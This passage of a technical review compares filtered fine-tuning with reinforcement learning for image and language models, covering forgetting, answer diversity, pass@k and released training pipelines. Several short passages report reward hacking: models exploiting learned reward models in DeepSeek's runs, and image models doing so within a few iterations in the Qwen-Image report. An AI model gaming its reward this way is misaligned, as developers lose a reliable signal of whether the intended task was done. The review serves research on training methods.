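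When Ping and colleagues trained on four rewards at once, Flow-DPPO with CPS had the best GenEval2 score, 51.6%, compared with 47.8% for GRPO-Guard and 39.9% for Flow-GRPO. On the 9-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-klein, trained on GenEval2 alone, it reached 92.6%, compared with 84.5% for Flow-GRPO. But in that run it ended further from the base model than Flow-GRPO with the same sampler.

The exact limit also saves samples. When Ping and colleagues trained on each batch twice, Flow-GRPO stopped improving or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. Reusing batches matters most when sampling takes a lot of compute, as it does for long videos.

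### DiffusionNFT: a supervised loss that uses bad images

In 2023, RWR differed from DDPO in two ways. It used the ordinary denoising loss, and it could not push the model away from bad images. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a supervised loss, but it learns from both good and bad images, so it falls between filtering and policy gradients.

DiffusionNFT first converts each reward into a number r from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the average for the prompt. It then adds noise to the finished image and minimizes

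r‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − u‖²,

where u is the true velocity for that image and noise, and

v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv,
v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv.

Here v is the prediction being trained and v_old is the sampling model's prediction. With β = 1, v⁺ is v, and v⁻ is the reflection of v through v_old. Fitting v⁻ to a bad picture therefore pushes v away from that picture.

Suppose that, for some noisy image, good pictures have a velocity of 3, bad ones have a velocity of 1, and both are equally likely. The old model then predicts 2. Filtering would move the prediction to 3, and so would DiffusionNFT with β = 1. With β = 0.1, DiffusionNFT's target is 12, ten times as far from the old prediction. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which adapts the method to generators that predict average velocities, explains that filtering trains the model to match the distribution of good images, whereas DiffusionNFT uses that distribution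 to find which direction to move the model's prediction.

Like other methods based on the denoising loss, DiffusionNFT works with any sampler and needs only finished images and their rewards. Zheng and colleagues also trained without guidance, which saves one prediction at every step.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in more than 5,000. The starting score is low because guidance was switched off. With guidance, the same base model scores 0.63. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. These speedups are in elapsed time, so they include the time saved by dropping guidance and don't show how many images each method needed.

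Training on five rewards in sequence produced one model with a GenEval score of 0.94 and a text accuracy of 0.91. The model scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not one of the training rewards, compared with 0.85 for the base model with guidance. Zheng and colleagues did not measure diversity.

Ping and colleagues found a smaller advantage for DiffusionNFT when they reran the comparison. On GenEval2 alone, it scored 64.5%, ahead of Flow-GRPO's 56.6% but behind GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO. Its HPSv2 score on unrelated prompts was 0.239, higher than either GRPO-Guard's or Flow-GRPO's. A method based on the denoising loss still beat Flow-GRPO in both studies, so this loss is unlikely to be the main reason RWR did badly in 2023.

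When Zheng and colleagues removed the bad images' part of the loss, rewards collapsed almost at once, whereas language models often do well when trained on good answers alone. This is puzzling because filtering and DiffusionNFT with β = 1 have the same target in the example above.

Flaws that good and bad images share may explain the difference. Suppose a short sampler distorts every picture, so that the velocities are 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 1. Filtering then moves the prediction to 3.5, which carries the distortion into the next round's images. DiffusionNFT still moves it to 3, because the distortion cancels between the good and bad images. Language models don't have this problem, because their tokens are sampled exactly from their own distribution. Zheng and colleagues found that cleaner samplers gave better results, but they did not test this explanation.

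Filtering can work for image models despite the collapse. With the bad images removed, the loss still gives an average image half the weight of the best one, which is a very weak filter. Keeping only the best image improved the same model in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and filtering had also worked on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

DiffusionNFT worked best when the sampling model was updated rapidly at first and more slowly later. Replacing it with the latest policy after every iteration, which gives the freshest samples, sped up early progress but made training unstable. Replacing it very slowly made learning too slow. In this method the sampling model also supplies v_old, the point from which the loss measures each change, so updating it slowly keeps the policy from moving too far at once.

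## What language models lose under each method

"Preserving the base model" can mean three things for a language model. The trained model may keep its old skills, such as writing code after training on chemistry questions. It may keep the variety of its answers to a single prompt. Or it may still solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts.

Researchers usually measure the loss of old skills by the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training. To measure variety, they sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. To measure how many problems a model can still solve, they use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

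Filtered fine-tuning looks like the most faithful method, because the model learns only from answers it already gives. There is also a mathematical argument for this. Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and let π₀⁺ be its distribution over correct answers. Any distribution q that produces only correct answers satisfies

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀⁺) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right is zero only when q is π₀⁺, so no other always-correct distribution is closer to the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this in *RL's Razor* and use it to explain why policy gradients change a model so little. But the identity assumes a perfect fit and covers only the training prompts, so experiments are needed to determine whether filtering is faithful in practice.

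### Variety of answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares best-of-16 and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and PPO had a KL penalty. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, used a sentence-embedding model to compare the summaries' meanings, and used a classifier to find contradictions between them.

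PPO's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the base model's on the first two measures and about as varied on the third. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, one per post, and found that PPO lost only a little variety. Even a small loss suggests that training had pulled all its summaries towards one style. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the base model's on the first two measures, so using a reward model doesn't by itself make text more uniform.

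They did not measure how much best-of-16's outputs vary for a single post. In the toy model, this variation depends on n. Two outputs are identical 46% of the time under the base model, 37% under best-of-2 and 59% under best-of-12. As n grows, selection first makes the most common output less dominant, then makes the highest-scoring one dominant.

Although PPO lost variety, it beat the base model on both summaries and instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its advantage held up best on unfamiliar instructions with several steps. Best-of-16 wrote better summaries than PPO but followed instructions less well.

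A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, which is odd because the penalty pulls the policy towards a more varied model. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a KL penalty prevented the collapse in variety.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on instruction following and safety, and added DPO and two related methods. Every method except one of the two related to DPO reduced variety on the sentence-embedding measure, but the methods hardly differed on a combined score. Kirk and colleagues had also found no meaningful differences on instruction following, and suspected that their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. The loss of variety is therefore well supported for summaries but less certain for longer answers.

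The retest also shows a disadvantage of staying close to the base model. On one set of unfamiliar harmful requests, the base model gave a harmful answer 91% of the time, best-of-16 74% and PPO 2%, although best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model. If the base model had a 9% chance of answering each request safely, 16 samples would include at least one safe answer 77% of the time, but best-of-16 returned a safe answer only 26% of the time. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few requests, or the reward model often scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

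Neither study included filtered fine-tuning. On mathematics problems, entropy fell faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, which counts against filtering as the more faithful method. However, this entropy measures variety in next tokens, not variety among whole answers, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

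### Old skills

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge and coding. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills, so one badly chosen learning rate could not decide the result.

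GRPO improved performance on the new task and left earlier abilities almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing much of the model's earlier ability. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of earlier ability.

The supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so this comparison doesn't test filtering. But Shenfeld and colleagues also trained on chemistry using REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. This method amounts to filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples, and it preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

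Models trained with SimPO on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers written by other models lost about as much of their old skills as models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The protection against forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own current answers, and it did not require wrong answers.

"RL's Razor" proposes that forgetting depends on KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the base model and π is the trained model. This KL averages over the base model's answers, while the one usually used in this field averages over the trained model's. The idea was tested on a small network that learned to label handwritten digits, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting was measured on the network's older skill of recognizing pictures of clothing. A quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared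 with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For language models, KL explained 71%.

The digit task also included a form of one-time filtering, though the paper does not call it that. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct label distribution that was closest to the base model's. By the identity above, this is the base model's distribution restricted to correct labels, which is what filtering its samples would produce. Supervised training on labels from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

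Language models gave the opposite result. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared one-time filtering with GRPO and with training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the filtering, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. The training tasks were IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) and Countdown. The table shows the average drop in score on the other tasks, including competition mathematics and two safety tests, in percentage points.

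| Model and training task | One-time filtering | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

One-time filtering was much less faithful than GRPO in every row. In half of them it did more damage than imitating a different model.

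The number of possible outputs may explain why results differ between the digit task and the language models. The digit network chooses among ten labels, whereas a language model can write a correct answer in very many ways. Five samples cover little of that distribution, and repeated training on them pulls the model towards those particular texts. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Drawing many more samples per prompt would be one way to do so.

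With a tenth of the default learning rate, one-time filtering caused less forgetting, but even ten passes over the data did not bring the new skill up to the same level.

Drawing new samples during training prevented most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the current policy at the start of each pass, then filtered them and trained on the rest. In tests on two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, models trained this way learned the new task at least about as well as those trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. ReST-EM, which also draws new samples every round, had caused no major decline on 23 other tasks in a large PaLM 2 model.

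Their test of REINFORCE, again with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, supports the same conclusion. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters lost no old skills after REINFORCE training on MMLU or Countdown. After training on IFEval, Llama lost 7.7 points and Qwen lost 2.9, compared with 3.4 and 0.2 under GRPO. But the models often learned much less with REINFORCE. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

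However, freshness cannot fully explain the difference in forgetting. Supervised training on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, although those answers came from a series of other policies. Chen and colleagues do not establish why.

They also question how well KL predicts forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six rows above, but in four of them the supervised method with the larger KL forgot less. KL therefore separates GRPO from the supervised methods but does not reliably rank the supervised methods. Pooling the tasks may also weaken the correlation, because KL was below 1 in some runs and above 1,000 in others.

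Chen and colleagues' explanation, which Lambert also describes, is based on the direction of the KL divergence. One would usually expect reinforcement learning to lose old behaviour more readily than supervised training, because the direction it uses lets the policy concentrate on one part of the target.

In a simulation with bell curves, that expectation held when the policy was a single curve. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new skill, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old skill under supervised training and 0.70 under reinforcement learning.

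When the policy had one curve for the old skill and another near the new one, supervised training lost 0.12 on the old skill. Reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it moved only the second curve. But it too caused forgetting when the new skill was far from anything the policy already did, so its advantage may shrink on tasks very unlike the base model's existing behaviour.

### Problems still within reach

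Training can raise average accuracy while reducing the number of problems a model ever solves. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the trained model always solves six and never solves the other four. The trained model leads at pass@1 by 60% to 10%. With nine attempts per problem, the base model solves 61% on average, while the trained model stays at 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them.

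Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

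*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports training runs on 2,000 competition problems in which pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. The paper links the loss of diversity to training for too long.

The choice of policy-gradient method made little difference. Yue and colleagues tested six, including PPO and GRPO, and each trained model's pass@1 was about 43 or 44 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

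Pass@k at large k depends heavily on small probabilities. If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 drops by less than a point, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%. Training on other problems could easily cause this drop. GRPO would rarely correct it, because all eight answers in a group of eight would usually be wrong.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the correct answers in mathematics, although a model may guess right given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. On a harder competition set, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

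The sampling settings may account for part of the gap. Both models sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If training raises one token's probability to 96%, this rule removes every alternative, so it restricts a lower-entropy model more. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's should reduce this effect. Doing so improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

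Another objection is that a high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognize the correct answer. With a verifier, 128 attempts are useful, but a user who sees only one answer benefits from the higher pass@1. Yue and colleagues agree that pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer, not how useful the model is.

The researchers also draw the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning of this kind does not create new reasoning ability, which is harder to establish. As evidence, they report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. They also left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

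*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. This is plausible because training on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until those also provide a training signal. Chaudhry found no clear difference between the base and GRPO models on counting problems at 64 attempts.

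Yue and colleagues did not test filtering, but two earlier experiments slightly favour it. With 96 attempts per problem, Havrilla and colleagues' model solved slightly more problems after expert iteration than after PPO. The large PaLM 2 model trained with ReST-EM outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested.

However, filtering might also cause the loss at large k. Zhu and colleagues trace that loss to updates on correct answers, which are the only updates filtering makes. The filtering results come from runs of only a few rounds, so they don't show what happens after hundreds of updates on fresh samples.

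Training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts allowed (k). In the experiments on old skills, however, training on another model's answers caused severe forgetting.

### Training for the best of k

If a developer plans to sample k answers and keep the best, training can optimize that result directly. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

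k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

Training for pass@k therefore gives hard prompts more weight and nearly ignores prompts that the model already solves often.

*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) extends this to answers that are not scored simply as right or wrong. The objective, *max@k*, is the expected highest reward among k answers. The trainer samples n answers and, for every possible subset of k, credits the subset's highest reward to each of its members. An answer's new reward is the sum of its credits divided by the number of subsets. A short formula gives this reward without listing the subsets, and the trainer then uses the new rewards in an ordinary policy gradient.

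The table applies the formula to eight answers marked right or wrong and shows how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Training for one answer (k = 1) | Training for the best of 4 (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.125 | 0 |

With five correct answers, every subset of four contains at least one, so improving the other answers would not raise any subset's best score. The reward therefore does not push the policy to become more certain about a problem it already solves often enough.

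Reusing a batch for several updates complicates the calculation because each subset then requires the product of k probability ratios. Bagirov and colleagues assume every ratio is close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms. This makes the calculation practical, but the approximation gets worse as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. Their own method improved max@k by up to 3.7 points over the baselines and also helped at smaller k.

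The choice of reward mattered more than these differences. When GRPO rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 fell to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%. Some of the loss can therefore come from a reward too sparse to learn from, whichever pass@k the training targets.

A very large k can make the signal sparse again. At k = 128, the gradient formula gives a weight of about 36 to a prompt with a 1% success rate, but only about 0.0002 to one with a 10% success rate. This weighting suits a developer who can check 128 answers to every question, but not one whose users will see only one answer, because training almost stops on problems that the model still gets wrong nine times out of ten.

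## How released models combine filtering and reinforcement learning

Experiments usually compare filtering and reinforcement learning (RL) as alternatives, but developers often use both on the same model. Lambert points out in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook, that filtering is hard to place in a pipeline because it can follow either instruction tuning or RL. Developers usually explain in their reports what each stage is for, but they rarely test whether another order would work as well, probably because repeating a full training run in a different order takes so much compute.

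### Llama 2: filtering first, then PPO

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, describes five successive versions. Meta collected human comparisons of the models' answers in weekly batches and used them to improve its reward models before training the next version. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only filtered fine-tuning, keeping the best answer to each prompt. After that, it ran PPO on the model produced by filtered fine-tuning.

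Meta describes filtering as having more breadth and PPO as having more depth. Filtering compares several answers to the same prompt, whereas Meta's PPO drew only one. PPO draws each new batch from a policy that has already learned from earlier batches, while a round of filtering draws all its answers from the same policy. Repeating the filtering over several model versions reduces the difference in depth. GRPO, a later method, compares several answers per prompt and also learns between batches.

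Sampling many answers helps only if the answers differ. After RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, Meta's name for all this preference training), the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3. Such a high temperature may have worked best because the model had lost variety and needed more randomness to produce different candidates.

Filtering also caused some forgetting. Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, and that version became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions. Meta says this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures for either effect.

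Meta checked for overoptimization by scoring its models with a second reward model trained on public preference data. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. This fits the later finding that retraining the reward model reduces overoptimization, but the scores can also agree because both reward models share a flaw.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for filtering. Meta trained the smaller models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*, and left studying the effect of this to future work. Meta also reports no version that ran PPO before filtering, so its choice of order isn't evidence that this order is best.

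### DeepSeek-R1: filtering between two stages of RL

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek began with RL alone, applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Programs assigned the rewards by checking each answer and its format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

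The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved hard problems but was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. It sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned the original base model on a few thousand of these examples.
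2. It trained this model with GRPO on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled several answers per problem from the RL-trained model and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again from the start on all 804,745.
4. It ran GRPO again, this time on both reasoning problems and general requests.

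The next table shows scores in percent after each stage. IFEval measures instruction following, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1, fine-tuning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2, RL | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
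| After stage 3, filtered fine-tuning | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4, RL | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Stage 3 is the most informative about filtering. A fresh copy of the base model, trained with only a supervised loss, became about as good at mathematics and programming as the RL-trained model that supplied its reasoning examples. But on counting problems, filtering the base model's own samples once hardly improved greedy accuracy. Filtering can evidently pass on a skill that RL has already made common, even where filtering the base model's samples would have done little to develop it.

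Still, the table follows a single sequence of stages. DeepSeek reports no run that skipped stage 3 or continued the first RL stage for longer, so the scores don't show that this order is necessary. Despite the extra stages, the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests. It scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

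In the last stage, DeepSeek had to rely on learned reward models for general requests. In one test, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, which amounts to early stopping for one part of the reward. It used no learned reward model for reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale RL.

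In these runs, DeepSeek replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the base model over a long run.

### Distillation compared with RL on a smaller model

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same roughly 800,000 examples. To test whether RL alone would have done as well, it trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. Each step used 512 answers, so the run generated over five million answers in total.

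| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on its own answers | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than RL on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. A less controlled comparison between smaller models also favors distillation. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 with RL, while the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 55.5% with distillation.

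The examples came from a much larger model that had itself learned to reason through RL, so this result compares a strong teacher's answers with a small model's own and does not show that filtering is better than policy gradients. A fair test of filtering would also have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its own correct answers, but DeepSeek does not report such a run. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

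DeepSeek did no RL on the distilled models, although it expected that RL could improve them substantially. It tested them on reasoning benchmarks, which would not detect a loss of other skills. Chen and colleagues found such a loss when they trained small models on a larger model's answers.

Other developers soon adopted parts of the recipe. Lambert names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following it.

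### Language models in 2026

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a pipeline similar to DeepSeek's. The model has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It takes images and text as input and outputs text, for tasks such as telling a robot where to grasp an object. Its developers first fine-tuned it on a broad mixture that included a few tens of thousands of reasoning examples, mainly to teach the format. They then used GRPO to develop the reasoning itself.

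Next, the developers drew four answers per question from the RL-trained model. They kept only answers that passed the verifier and whose reasoning a language model judged coherent and grounded in the image, and they favoured questions on which the four samples agreed. They used the remaining examples, about a million, to retrain the model from its pretrained checkpoint.

They say they took this approach because RL is an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale, and because continuing from the RL-trained policy would have preserved its narrow range of outputs. The second reason is consistent with the loss of entropy that other researchers measured under GRPO. Restarting removes RL's changes to the weights, but it may not make the answers more varied, because the RL-trained policy also wrote the new training data.

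The final stage trained two copies of the model with GRPO and then merged their parameters. One copy learned from graded rewards, such as those based on the distance between a predicted point and the correct one, and the other learned from all-or-nothing rewards, such as those for multiple-choice answers. The developers explain that the graded tasks favour short, decisive answers while the others benefit from longer reasoning, so training a single policy on both would require a compromise.

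The finished model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the best model of similar size. Because this compares whole models, it can't show how much each stage contributed. The developers also say that one round of filtering was enough, but give no figures for this. There are plausible reasons for the sequence they used, but these results don't establish that it works better than the alternatives.

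Other reports from 2026 arrange similar parts differently:

- *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful answers from preliminary RL runs to the data for supervised fine-tuning, so RL contributes to a stage that comes before the main RL run.
- *GLM-5* (2026) describes improving the supervised data with both RL and filtering, then running separate RL stages for reasoning, for tasks that require many actions, and for general style. A last stage of distillation counters the loss of skills from one stage to the next.
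- *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9 million samples teaches format and breadth, so that RL need not spend its budget on them. Six stages then train reasoning, coding, instruction following and the use of tools. RL from human feedback comes last, to improve open-ended answers that no program can verify.
- *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation second, after supervised fine-tuning and before RL.

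GLM-5 and Muse Glimmer both use *on-policy* distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and a teacher supplies a target probability distribution for every next token. This gives the student fresh samples, as RL does, but with far more information than one score per answer. GLM-5's developers use it at the end, after RL, to repair earlier skills, while Muse Glimmer's use it before RL to prepare the model. This difference is a further sign that developers have not settled on one order, and the descriptions of these stages are not tests of any order.

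### Image models in 2026

In *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), supervised fine-tuning improves the look of the images and the model's interpretation of prompts, and GRPO then trains the model towards human preferences. The model entered a public ranking of image generators in eighth place, but a ranking of the finished model doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two policies from the same base model, one to generate images from text and one to edit existing images, each with its own set of reward models. They then distilled both policies into a single student that started from the base model.

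The distillation is on-policy here too. The student generates an image, and at every denoising step the trainer minimizes

‖v(x_t) − v*(x_t)‖²,

where v is the student's velocity, v* is that of the teacher for the task, and x_t is a noisy image from the student's own path. The student therefore learns to correct its errors in the situations it actually reaches, and this stage needs no reward model.

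Xu and colleagues filter prompts instead of images. Before RL, the base model generates several images for each prompt, and they keep only prompts where the gap between the best and worst reward exceeds a threshold. This is close to GRPO's own selection of prompts, except that they select only once, before training. On counting problems, similar filtering gave GRPO no clear benefit, but filtering can still avoid wasting compute on prompts with almost no signal.

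They also found that training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. Training on a subset, mostly the early, noisy steps, slowed the reward hacking. Barceló and colleagues had blamed overoptimization of those same early steps for a loss of variety in faces. The two findings are compatible, because a model can avoid visible artifacts and still produce pictures that resemble one another. The benchmark and the public votes in this report would not reveal a loss of variety.

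The full pipeline raised the model's score on a benchmark of image quality and prompt following from 55.2 to 57.8. In public comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 78 points for generation and 93 for editing. Under the usual Elo formula, the trained model would win about 61% and 63% of direct comparisons with the base model. The votes are stronger evidence than the benchmark score because people cast them without knowing which model made which image.

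The support for individual choices is weaker. Xu and colleagues compared their pipeline with a single GRPO run on both tasks, and compared three ways of using guidance. Guidance during both sampling and training made the images collapse. Without guidance in either, the reward rose steadily, but the model lost artistic styles and the likenesses of celebrities. They therefore used guidance only for sampling. For both comparisons they show example images without measurements, which is enough to show that the alternatives sometimes failed but not how often.

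### Memory, infrastructure, inspection and cost

DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO partly because GRPO saves memory by not needing a value function, and partly because PPO needs more tuning. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. Even with GRPO, the policy, the reference model and any reward model all need GPU memory, so DeepSeek moves each one out when its part of the step is finished. Filtering avoids much of this swapping because a developer can generate, score and train at separate times.

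Infrastructure matters because RL has to alternate between generating answers and updating the model. Each PPO iteration on Meta's 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so the 200 to 400 iterations Meta ran took 18 to 37 hours. Splitting the weights across machines for training made generation about 20 times slower, until Meta gathered a full copy on each machine before generating. Filtering also benefits from faster generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt and more than doubling the sampling speed with better memory management.

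Filtering can also be preferable to RL when verification is slow. Testing a change to a large program takes so long that DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering, and R1 improved little on those tasks. DeepSeek proposed either filtering software engineering data or running the tests in the background while training continues.

Developers who can inspect the training data can remove answers that are correct but undesirable. DeepSeek's filter discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. During RL, DeepSeek had to turn the language rule into a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

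After training, a majority vote over 64 answers raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, but it takes 64 times as much compute per question. Lambert notes that companies often use techniques related to best-of-n in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, where customers pay for the extra compute.

Distillation shifts computation from inference to training. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, 41,000 on R1 and 5,000 on creating the supervised data, which it could reuse for all six smaller models. How much this saves per answer depends on the student. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model needs about a twentieth of R1's memory for its weights, but it uses nearly as many parameters per token, 32 billion compared with 37 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model uses about a fifth as many as R1, and scored 92.8% on MATH-500 compared with R1's 97.3%. For images, Xu and colleagues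 trained a student to reproduce the effect of guidance with one prediction per denoising step instead of two.
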